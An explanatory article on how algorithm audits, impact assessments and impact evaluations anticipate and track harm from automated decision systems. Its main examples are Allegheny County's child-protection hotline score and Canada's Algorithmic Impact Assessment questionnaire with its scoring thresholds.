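# Algorithm audits and impact assessments: how they anticipate and track harm from AI systems

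## What audits and impact assessments of algorithms are

Algorithm audits and impact assessments are methods for finding out whether software harms people when it makes or informs decisions about them. An algorithm audit examines such a system against a stated standard or hypothesis, with the aim of holding someone to account. An impact assessment, begun before the system goes into use, is a structured study of how it could affect people and how to prevent harm. A related method, impact evaluation, measures the system's actual effects on people after it goes into use. These methods come from civil-rights research, accounting, environmental law and the evaluation of public policy, and researchers and governments began to apply them to algorithms mainly in the 2010s.

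### A score for calls to a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse. Most reports allege neglect instead, and for these a call screener recommends whether to investigate, subject to a supervisor's approval. Until 2016, screeners relied on the call and on county records about the family. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) notes that screeners had little guidance on how to weigh those records and never learned what happened to the families, so they had few chances to improve.

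In August 2016 Allegheny County gave its child welfare hotline screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). The tool draws on county records about everyone named in the report, including past welfare contacts, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which used two statistical models. For each child, one estimated the probability of removal from the home and the other the probability of a further call to the hotline. The tool converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, with each rank covering a twentieth of the cases, and showed the screener the highest rank that any child in the report had received from either model. If any child's removal score reached 18, investigation became the default, and the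 screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn the report away.

Several things can go wrong before such a tool scores its first call, starting with the designers' choice of what to predict. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts removal from the home, which is a decision by the authorities. A child can be harmed at home without anyone stepping in, and some removals are mistakes.

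The designers also have to choose how to show the result. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an outside audit by a US civil-rights organisation, describes a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, whose score is low. But the tool gives the household the highest of its children's scores, so the family counts as high risk because of the 15-year-old, who was not the subject of the call. On county records from 2010 to 2014, this method classed 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Developers can run this calculation before launch because it needs only old records.

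Other faults appear only in use. Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros and that screeners had seen wrong scores in some cases. A test on stored data would have missed the fault because it lay in the live queries. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, which supports keeping a person in that role. Families were in no position to catch the error, because they and their lawyers may not know the scores, according to Associated Press reporting on the website of the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation. A slower problem is that a high score prompts an investigation, which can end in a removal that then counts as a correct prediction.

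The county commissioned an ethical analysis before launch, as well as studies of how staff used the tool after launch and what it changed. The ACLU later published a critical outside analysis of how particular design choices affected families' scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, compared the decisions people made before and after its introduction and found that racial disparities in investigations and removals fell. These last two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the ACLU and Rittenhouse and colleagues were studying different questions. The word "audit" alone doesn't tell a reader which question was studied.

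### Four approaches under two names

*Examining the Black Box* (2020) addresses confusion over the terms "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote it with DataKind UK, a charity that brings volunteer data scientists to social causes. From the literature and conversations with experts, they concluded that people were using the two terms for four kinds of work.

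Computer scientists took the term "audit" from social science, where an audit study is a targeted test for discrimination. In everyday speech, an audit is closer to what accountants do, a broad check on whether an organisation follows the rules. The institute calls the narrow kind a bias audit. It tests one hypothesis, for instance that a system's decisions differ by race, usually by comparing inputs with outputs without seeing the code. A clean result covers only that hypothesis, so a system that treats men and women alike may still discriminate in some other way. The institute's example is Gender Shades, a study of commercial face-analysis software. The broad kind, a regulatory inspection, examines the whole system and the organisation around it, so it needs either legal powers or the organisation's cooperation. An inspector may run a bias audit as part of the inspection.

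The institute distinguishes two kinds of impact assessment by timing. An algorithmic risk assessment starts before deployment, the point at which a system begins to affect real people or decisions. The people who build or buy the system carry out the assessment, and they can see details that outsiders cannot. An algorithmic impact evaluation comes after deployment and measures the system's effects on a population, as a Stanford study did for the Allegheny tool.

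| Approach | When | Who does it | Where the method comes from | Maturity, as judged in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | After deployment | Researchers, investigative journalists, data scientists | Social-science audit studies | More established for algorithms, but limited in scope |
| Regulatory inspection | After deployment, possibly ongoing | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | Regulatory auditing in other fields, such as finance | Emerging; regulators still need skills and capacity, while company compliance teams are further along |
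| Impact assessment (the institute's "algorithmic risk assessment") | Before deployment, possibly ongoing | Creators or commissioners of the system | Environmental and data protection impact assessments | Some established methods in other fields; new to algorithms and short of evidence |
| Impact evaluation (the institute's "algorithmic impact evaluation") | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Evaluations of public policy | Established method; new to algorithms and short of evidence |

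From here on, "impact assessment" means only the study begun before deployment, and "impact evaluation" means only the later measurement. A harm is damage to someone's life or rights, such as the needless break-up of a family. An impact is what an assessment measures as a proxy for harm, such as a difference in how often investigators visit two groups.

Judgements of the field's maturity have changed less than its vocabulary. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) still describes AI auditing as a new field without the standard tools and metrics of finance or healthcare. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as any independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implied purpose. This definition covers both of the institute's kinds of audit but excludes abstract fairness research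 that examines no particular system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) includes "large-scale impact audits", which fall under impact evaluation, among its types of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with deep access to confidential information verify the safety claims and examine the practices of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In the institute's terms, this looks most like a regulatory inspection, except that private organisations would do the work.

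Writers also disagree about who counts as an internal auditor. Birhane and colleagues include anyone under contract to the organisation being audited. By their definition, a firm that a platform hires to meet its audit duty under the EU's Digital Services Act is an internal auditor, even though the law calls it independent. The more common definition, used below, is that employees of the organisation that builds or uses the system carry out internal audits, and outsiders, paid or not, carry out external ones. The distinction Birhane and colleagues make is still useful, because a hired outsider often depends on the client for its fee.

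### Where the methods come from

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the bias audit to activism in the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence of discrimination. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so information was their main means of persuasion. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits that showed how common discrimination against Black renters and homebuyers was. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) explains that in such an audit, two testers who are closely matched except in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers look for a pattern across many pairs. Later studies used written applications instead of testers. In the best known, researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four invented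 résumés each, and applicants with names that suggested they were Black got markedly fewer callbacks. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the approach to algorithms, with real or simulated users in place of the testers.

Each of these changes gave researchers more control but let them see less of the process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Much of the discrimination came after the callback. An audit of a hotline score would likewise miss part of the process if it examined only the score and not what the screener does next.

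The broad sense of "audit" comes from financial auditing. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) recount in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. Most bias audits of algorithms still don't examine a system's inner workings, though regulatory inspections attempt to.

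Impact assessment descends from the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to write a statement on the effects of major projects. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), agencies also had to respond formally to every public comment, even those outside their remit. People harmed by a decision can challenge it in court. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes how communities used such challenges to get environmental justice into the assessments, and argues that the main lesson for algorithms is that accountability relationships matter more than what the form contains. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, modeled its 2018 proposal for algorithmic impact assessments at public agencies on environmental statements. An assessment that a company completes in private lacks the public comments and court challenges.

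Impact evaluation comes from the study of public policy, where the difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the policy. A randomised trial is the best way to find out. When randomising is impossible, evaluators use quasi-experiments, such as comparing trends before and after a change. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) uses this approach.

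### The case for looking before launch

Three of the four approaches usually start after deployment. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, noted that journalists and academics had exposed harm in many deployed systems, but only after those systems had hurt people. Developers could act sooner, but they found it hard to identify harmful effects of their own systems before launch, and after launch a problem can be difficult or impossible to trace to its source. Outsiders have trouble helping to trace it because they can usually see only a model's outputs, while companies guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Verma and colleagues add that a late external audit delays the remedy, and harm can spread in the meantime.

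Ordinary quality testing is not enough to catch these harms. Raji and colleagues compare an AI system to a power plant that produces electricity without interruption while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, a hotline score can meet its accuracy target and still burden one group of families more than its developers would defend in public.

One proposal is a five-stage internal audit, in which a dedicated team of employees checks a system against the organisation's declared principles while colleagues are still building it.

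The first aim of an audit is to anticipate negative consequences. The paper by Raji and colleagues includes an invented client who wants a tool to screen for child abuse. If the tool wrongly flagged families (false positives), it would overwhelm the staff and could separate parents from children who might have recovered together. False negatives could leave a child injured or dead. Writing down these risks before launch lets the company consider whether to take the job at all, and Raji and colleagues accept that it may decide to stall or cancel the project.

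An internal audit can also help engineers reduce harm, because they get its findings while they can still change the design. In the ACLU's example, they might show the screener a separate score for each of three children.

The third use is to define adverse outcomes and monitor for them. A team that agrees before launch on what counts as a bad result knows what to watch for afterward. For instance, routinely comparing live inputs with stored records would probably have revealed Allegheny's false zeros sooner.

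Raji and colleagues expect internal audits to anticipate feedback loops and system-level risks. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or is judged by. System-level risks come from the way components, people and institutions interact, and can arise even if each part works as specified.

The case for internal audits rests mostly on analogy. Raji and colleagues point to industries with a long tradition of documented checks, above all aviation, where about one commercial flight in two million has an accident. But aviation also has regulators and legal duties, so its record is not evidence of what internal audits achieve alone. Raji and colleagues themselves describe internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. They illustrate their procedure on two invented clients and do not test it on a working product. They also concede that internal auditors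 share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Outsiders have further reason for doubt because, as Verma and colleagues note, organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with them.

Government testers have since provided more direct evidence for early checks. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested frontier models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This shows that people other than a developer's employees can also do early checks. But checks need to be repeated. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, to the software around it or to the way people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A model can also pose a danger before it is released to the public,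 or even if it never is, because a company can put it to work internally.

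## Listing the harms a system could cause

In an impact assessment, a team starts from a description of a planned system and lists the ways the system could hurt people. The later steps depend on that list, because the team can't score, test for or monitor a harm that nobody has thought of. Yet a review of more than 300 AI auditing tools, cited in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), found far less work on discovering harms than on evaluating technical performance.

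### From a description to a list

The description has to cover a single use, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Bogucka and colleagues divide a use into five parts: its purpose, the technical capability behind it, the domain, the organisation that deploys it and the people it affects. For the Allegheny hotline score, the purpose is to help screeners decide which reports to investigate, and the capability is estimating how likely a child is to be removed from home. The domain is child welfare, the deployer is the county, and the people affected are the children and adults in each report.

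Assessors then consider how people might use the system, including in ways its designers did not plan. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024) presents an assessment template for researchers at technology companies. The template separates harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. If a high hotline score led to the investigation of a safe family, that would be harm from intended use. A court that took the score as proof of abuse would be misusing it by accident, and an employee who looked up a former partner's family would be deliberately abusing the system.

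Asking about accidental misuse separately from malicious use seems to help. Two of the researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed could think only of malicious uses of their work, and trusted governments or company lawyers to deal with those. When they worked on the template, both also found accidental misuses. The interviewees also tended to think of existing customers and forget everyone else, so the template lists possible stakeholders, from individuals and marginalised groups to industries and governments.

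A list of possible harms can also draw on past failures of similar systems. Farsight, a tool for people prototyping AI applications, retrieves incident reports that resemble the user's prompt. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a newer tool that ranks past incidents by technical, operational and user-facing attributes, because products with similar descriptions can differ in who runs them and how.

Assessors often draw out harms by asking a set of plain questions. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024), a large audio-streaming company asked its teams about realistic worst cases, sources of risk such as the training data, and downstream effects. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) adapts two group exercises. In a Futures Wheel, a team writes a trend in the middle of a board, for instance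 that chatbot companions have become mainstream. It then adds what would happen next, and what would follow from that, in three rings around the trend. In Empathy Mapping, the team chooses one affected person and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.

Each harm listed should be specific enough for someone to act on. Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too vague a risk for a chatbot companion, but that a developer could try to prevent a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot. After listing the harms, users of the template by Deng and colleagues judge how likely and large each one is, how concentrated its effects are and how soon it might occur. They then set priorities and record who should act. Internal auditors often rank risks with a failure modes and effects analysis, a table of how each part of a system could fail.

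### A taxonomy applied to the hotline score

A taxonomy of harms gives assessors a checklist, so that they don't stop at the kinds they already had in mind. Ashar and colleagues summarise one that researchers built in two steps. In 2017 Kate Crawford distinguished harms of allocation from harms of representation, and in 2023 Renee Shelby and colleagues added three further types. Applied to a score like Allegheny's, the five types suggest harms such as these, which are illustrations and not findings about the tool:

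| Type of harm | Meaning | Possible harm from a hotline score | What an assessor could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | A system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly | Safe families face investigations while a child in danger gets no visit | Investigation rates by group |
| Representation | A system stereotypes or demeans a group | Parents with a record of mental health treatment look dangerous because of the record | No obvious measure |
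| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Scores are less reliable for families with few county records | Error rates by group |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relationships between people | Parents and relatives stop trusting each other after a report | Interviews or surveys |
| Social system | A system has large-scale effects on society | Families avoid public services because using them creates records | Use of services over several years |

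A developer who thought only about accuracy would probably reach the third row and miss the last two. But the categories are less distinct than the table suggests. The streaming company, for example, counted poor service as a harm of allocation because it considered good service a resource.

The choice of template also affects which harms get listed. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, report that researchers had counted 38 assessment methods by 2021. Existing templates often left out effects on the environment, democracy, safety, human agency or the economy. In one study they cite, students who played roles in an organisation judged a system's risks, and who was responsible for them, differently depending on the template they used.

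### Harms that nobody measures

Crawford observed that harms of allocation are immediate and easy to quantify, while harms of representation are diffuse and slow. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that this kind of difference affects which harms an assessment captures. A harm depends on the circumstances of the person who suffers it, but institutions act on impacts because they can compare those across cases. Someone has to construct each measure of impact, and a harm without one tends to be left out of the assessment.

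An environmental assessment can leave out the harms to people that it is meant to prevent. An assessor estimates how much pollution a project would add to a river, compared with not going ahead, but doesn't measure the resulting illness, inedible crops or lost enjoyment of the river. Linking the pollutant to those harms takes several kinds of expertise. A chemist can follow a toxin through groundwater and a clinician knows what it does to the body, but it may take a developmental psychologist to say how it affects children's learning.

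The most developed measures for algorithms compare how a system classifies demographic groups, especially those protected by US employment discrimination law. Metcalf and colleagues therefore expect assessors to find disparities between these groups and overlook much else. A difference in investigation rates, for example, is real, but it is "constructed" in the sense that somebody decided to count it.

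Metcalf and colleagues' starkest example is a human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the company commissioned in 2018 from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. Under the right to security, the consultants listed as an impact that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. They did not describe what had happened to people as a result. By then, 650,000 Rohingya had been forced to flee to Bangladesh, and critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in the conflict. Metcalf and colleagues report that the assessment left out the refugee crisis.

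The problem also makes it hard to know when a list is complete. Assessors can only defend the list by pointing to the assessment that produced it, but their only evidence that the assessment was adequate is the harms it found. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They propose that affected communities and several kinds of experts agree on what to count, and that a body with the power to demand changes judge the result.

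The argument rests on history and a few cases, so it doesn't show how many harms assessments usually lose. A badly described harm can also still lead to action. After the Myanmar assessment and public pressure, Facebook removed accounts linked to the country's military, including its commander-in-chief's. Still, the argument supports describing each harm in plain words beside its measure, and keeping entries that have no measure, as a precaution.

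### Who draws up the list

Those who build or buy a system usually list the harms it could cause. Ashar and colleagues analysed 107 assessments by teams at a streaming company and interviewed eight employees. The teams worked on recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions. Trained representatives helped them fill in a form with more than two dozen questions.

These teams could use their inside knowledge to identify harms. One system generated compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks. Popularity rankings could hide newer musicians, and errors in payment systems could cancel valid subscriptions. Listeners in new markets might get worse recommendations because the company had little data about them. No single framework fitted everything the teams reported, although Crawford's and Shelby's came closest.

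Many of the teams also ran only one system in a long chain and could not see how the whole chain would affect a listener. They lacked measures of harm and thresholds for action, and had trouble fitting the work in among other commitments. A team can therefore list a harm but fail to act on it because the harm hasn't been measured. Some assessments did lead to changes, including better recommendations and less use of personal data. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the process did not directly involve artists or listeners who might have experienced the harms.

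Builders may also have reasons to keep quiet about harms they foresee. One junior researcher told Deng and colleagues of a worry that people, especially under-18s, would misuse a face-swapping algorithm. The researcher never raised it because the manager was excited and the researcher didn't want to be "a buzz killer." A better form can't do much about this reluctance, though it can help people who are willing to look for harms.

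Deng and colleagues tested their template by giving it to 15 research interns at one company for a week. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on it and rated its help in identifying negative impacts at 4.07 out of 5. One intern, who was developing technology for blind people, had assumed the technology could do no harm, then found unintended consequences and planned to change the design. All 15 said they would recommend the template, but eight were neutral or negative about using it again, and several found it too long. Because the study had no comparison group and the scores are the interns' own opinions, it shows that they found the exercise useful, but not that it helped them produce better lists of harms.

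People who work with a system every day add harms that differ from those in general taxonomies, which for language models include toxic content, bias, privacy violations and false statements. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), educators and providers of educational technology also described weaker learning and social development, heavier workloads and less autonomy for teachers. Testing a model's outputs would not reveal any of these harms, because they arise from how students, teachers and schools use the model.

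Spotting a harm sometimes takes local knowledge. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawaiʻi, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In one example they give, ChatGPT wrote that Hawaiians first welcomed Captain James Cook, tensions grew and he died there. It left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. The answer could easily pass a check for false statements. The educators wanted tools that trace where knowledge comes from, because genealogy is important in Hawaiian culture. Their concerns may not apply elsewhere, but the example shows why a general checklist is not enough to find such harms.

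Involving affected people takes longer than circulating a form. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, launched in 2023 by the US research institute Data & Society, develops assessments through prolonged work with communities. In its pilots, community organisations have helped assess a city government's trial of object detection, and community members have tested a chatbot meant for survivors of gender-based violence.

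Crowds are quicker to recruit, and Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used one to decide which harms deserved attention. First, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios about everyday activities, each with two reasonable options. The researchers then had the model choose between the options while playing invented people of different races, genders or political views, and kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Because they searched for such cases and discarded the rest, the number doesn't show how common the bias is.

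Next, 500 US adults compared pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and picked the one that more urgently needed review. They favoured cases that were widely relevant, had high stakes or showed every member of a group making the same choice. The size of the disparity mattered less, so ranking cases by disparity alone would have missed much of what concerned them. But they also overlooked some stereotypes, which suggests that a crowd may miss a harm because it is familiar. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to sound a siren on meeting a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic.

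### Lists written with language models

Several tools use language models to propose harms. AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could affect different stakeholders. In *ECHO* (2025), a model drafts a list of stakeholders for a field such as healthcare, and the tool pairs each of them with every type of AI bias in a short scenario. People and models then choose the resulting harms from a taxonomy. The systematic pairing makes it hard to overlook a combination, but they can't select a harm that the taxonomy lacks.

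Models can also prompt people to think of harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 45 participants described the possible benefits and harms of a health application. One group started straight away, another first read AI-written stories about the application, and another discussed such stories with simulated experts. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, 79.1% of answers fell into three types: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy.

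The researchers measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. H is zero if all answers fall into one type and about 4.09 if they are spread evenly over 17 types. The groups scored 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with discussion, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types (2 to the power of H). Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political and civic harms, or violence that technology makes easier.

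The difference in range is large, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Some participants may have repeated harms from the stories, and a person who names 13 types of harm may still miss the one that occurs. The two people who sorted the answers into types also agreed only moderately.

Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Each team listed the risks of either a chatbot companion or a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants, and other people rated the risks. Some teams could ask a tool built on GPT-4.1 for hints, related incidents or help with grouping ideas, while others worked without it. For the chatbot, teams with the tool listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Raters found the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe. For the kidney system, teams listed 46 risks with the tool and 42 without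 it. Plausibility and severity did not differ significantly, but the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to that use.

Perhaps more important, people more often identified systemic and long-term risks, while the tool's suggestions mostly concerned the model's capabilities. In the kidney case, a model might list misread patient data as a risk but omit the effect on public trust in organ donation. Participants also reported being less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short. Few teams took part, and the raters came from law and AI engineering rather than transplant medicine. Newer models have surpassed GPT-4.1, so they may do better on the specialist case. For now, it seems sensible for a team to write its own list first and then use a model to look for gaps, as many participants preferred.

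### How often predictions come true

These experiments measured plausibility, variety or users' opinions, but not which harms later occurred. A long list of plausible harms could still contain many false alarms and miss the worst outcome. Ashar and colleagues note a surprising lack of research on whether assessments work at scale.

Environmental assessment has a longer record to check. In 1991 Ralf Buckley published an audit of predictions in Australian environmental impact statements. Only about 3% of the statements had monitoring data good enough to test their predictions. The quantified predictions Buckley could test were 44% accurate on average, and less accurate when the impact turned out worse than predicted. Accuracy here means how close the predicted size of an impact came to its actual size, not the share of predictions that came true.

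This is a reason for caution about AI, because environmental assessors had an easier task in some respects. They could often predict a physical quantity, such as the amount of a pollutant, and measure it later. Lists of AI harms usually describe what could happen without giving a frequency or a date, so the 44% can't serve as an estimate for them. An audit of predictions also misses harms that nobody predicted. Metcalf and colleagues point out that environmental risk assessments helped set permitted levels of exposure, and that researchers later linked once-permitted levels of lead to cognitive and behavioural effects in children.

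A more direct test would compare lists of harms written before launch with incidents recorded afterwards. Farsight and *RiskLens* use incident records to suggest harms at the start. The records would be an incomplete check on the lists because they contain only harms that someone noticed and reported. A correct warning would look like a false alarm if the harm went unrecorded, as when families quietly avoid public services, or if the warning led the developers to fix the problem in time.

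Assessors could make such tests easier by writing entries as predictions. For a hotline score, the entry "bias against parents with mental health records" could become a prediction that, within a year of launch, screeners will investigate these parents more often than similar parents without such records, but will not find more children in danger. The county could then check this prediction against its own data if it had recorded how often screeners investigated both groups before launch.

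## Scoring a planned system by questionnaire

Canada's federal government scores planned automated decision systems with a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Officials answer fixed questions about a system, and the total score determines which safeguards the department must put in place. The assessment supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government launched the directive in March 2019 and has required all new automated decision systems to comply since April 2020.

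The AI Now Institute proposed in 2018 that public agencies assess their own systems, tell the public about them before acquiring them, invite comments, give outside researchers access and offer people a way to challenge decisions. Canada's rules also include self-assessment, publication and a right to challenge decisions. The questionnaire gives points for consultation, but a department doesn't have to open its project to public comment.

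### Which systems need a form, and when

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions and any system they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It also covers older systems that a department significantly modifies. Software falls under the directive if it gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation that bears on someone's rights or interests, even if it doesn't use AI or make the decision itself. A federal version of the Allegheny hotline score would therefore need an assessment, even though a person decides whether to investigate.

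The directive exempts software that only applies a rule fixed in law, such as a minimum age, and research that affects no real clients. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency or the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the directive's requirements as they safely can.

A department completes the form at least twice, first at the start of design, when the result can still influence what it builds, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the finished system. It must publish the second version in English and French on the government's open data portal. After that, it reviews the assessment on a schedule it sets and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

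A system needs a new assessment if, for example, it gains analytical capabilities, serves a different population or supports another service. Security patches don't require one, and neither does retraining a model if it still works in much the same way. The department has to judge whether it does.

### From answers to an impact level

The version described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to reduce risk. Each area has a fixed maximum score:

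| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, income and the environment, how long a decision lasts, and whether anyone can reverse it. The data questions cover matters such as personal information and security classification. A department earns mitigation points for measures such as checking data quality, keeping audit trails and giving people a way to appeal.

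The points from the risk areas make up the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. If it reaches 80%, the form deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives one of four impact levels:

| Level | Share of maximum | Peer review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | Not required | The system may make it |
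| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may make it |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make it |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | Required | A person must make it |

The peer review rules come from a guide by the Government of Canada (2025). The directive's 2023 text contains the rule on final decisions and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, also requires specific points for human intervention at Levels III and IV. The law firm Osler lists other safeguards that can depend on the level, including staff training, backup plans for an outage and approval by a department's most senior official or the Treasury Board. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its outcomes and let people challenge decisions.

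Suppose a planned system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum of 169 and puts it at Level III. If the department scores at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80% threshold, the form cuts the raw score by 15%. The score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the system stays at Level III.

### What the scoring rewards

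In this example, a single mitigation point determines whether a person must make the final decision. Raising the mitigation score from 0 to 61 earns no deduction, and raising it from 62 to 77 earns no further deduction. A threshold is easy to apply, and it gives a department just short of it a reason to add a safeguard. But it also gives that department a reason to answer a borderline question in its own favor.

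The deduction changes the level only if the raw score is slightly above a boundary. At the boundary between Levels II and III, it lowers the level for raw scores from about 51% to 59%. A system with a raw score of 110, or 65%, stays at Level III even with perfect mitigation, because the deduction lowers the score only to 93.5, or 55%, though its safeguards may still protect people.

Because the weights are fixed and the points are added up, a system with grave effects and simple data can score lower than one with milder effects and complicated data. Data can contribute more points than impact, and the two areas together make up 63% of the maximum. A system with full marks for impact and decision but no points in other areas would have 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, and would be only Level II, however serious its effects. It still makes sense to count data, because sensitive data can cause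 harm.

Consultation carries little weight by comparison. A department that earns none of the 10 points for it can still get 67 out of 77 for mitigation, or 87%, and qualify for the deduction. Fixed weights make it easy for outsiders to check the sums and harder for a department to argue that its project deserves special treatment. But outsiders can't tell from the sums whether the weights reflect how much harm each factor causes.

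The government also instructs officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when scoring mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate risk by counting an unknown danger as a small one. If 6 of the 90 points in the example came from questions the team couldn't yet answer, the raw score would fall to 84, or just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II without any deduction.

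This problem is likely to be worst at the start of design, when a team knows least about its system. The second assessment can correct it, but only if someone has found the missing answers by then. Choosing the highest-scoring option for unknown risks would inflate some early scores, but it would give teams a reason to find those answers.

### A published assessment

One published assessment at the low end of the scale covers a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model date from May 2024 at the latest, so they predate the tool's 2025 update. In May 2024 the tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

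The model helps manage the programme's workload, which the department changed to prioritise active claims. If a client asks about their file, officers go ahead with a recalculation. A separate branch reviews contentious issues that claimants have not declared. For the system's capabilities, officials ticked "content generation", which includes sorting and triaging large data sets.

The system's raw score was 30 and its mitigation score was 29. Its current score was also 30, so the deduction did not apply. The form placed it at Level I. The questions have changed since that assessment, but as a rough comparison, 30 points would be 18% of the 2026 maximum for risk, and 29 would be 38% of the maximum for mitigation.

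At Level I, the form required no peer review, no notice to clients, and no Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how effects differ by gender and other characteristics. The low mitigation score did not affect the level, since Level I is already the lowest.

One safeguard depends on clients asking about their files, but without required notice, they may not know that a model affects the order of work and may have less reason to ask. The level is also based on the department's own answers, which no outside expert has to check at Level I. If officials underestimate the risks, the system can therefore avoid the review that might have caught their mistake.

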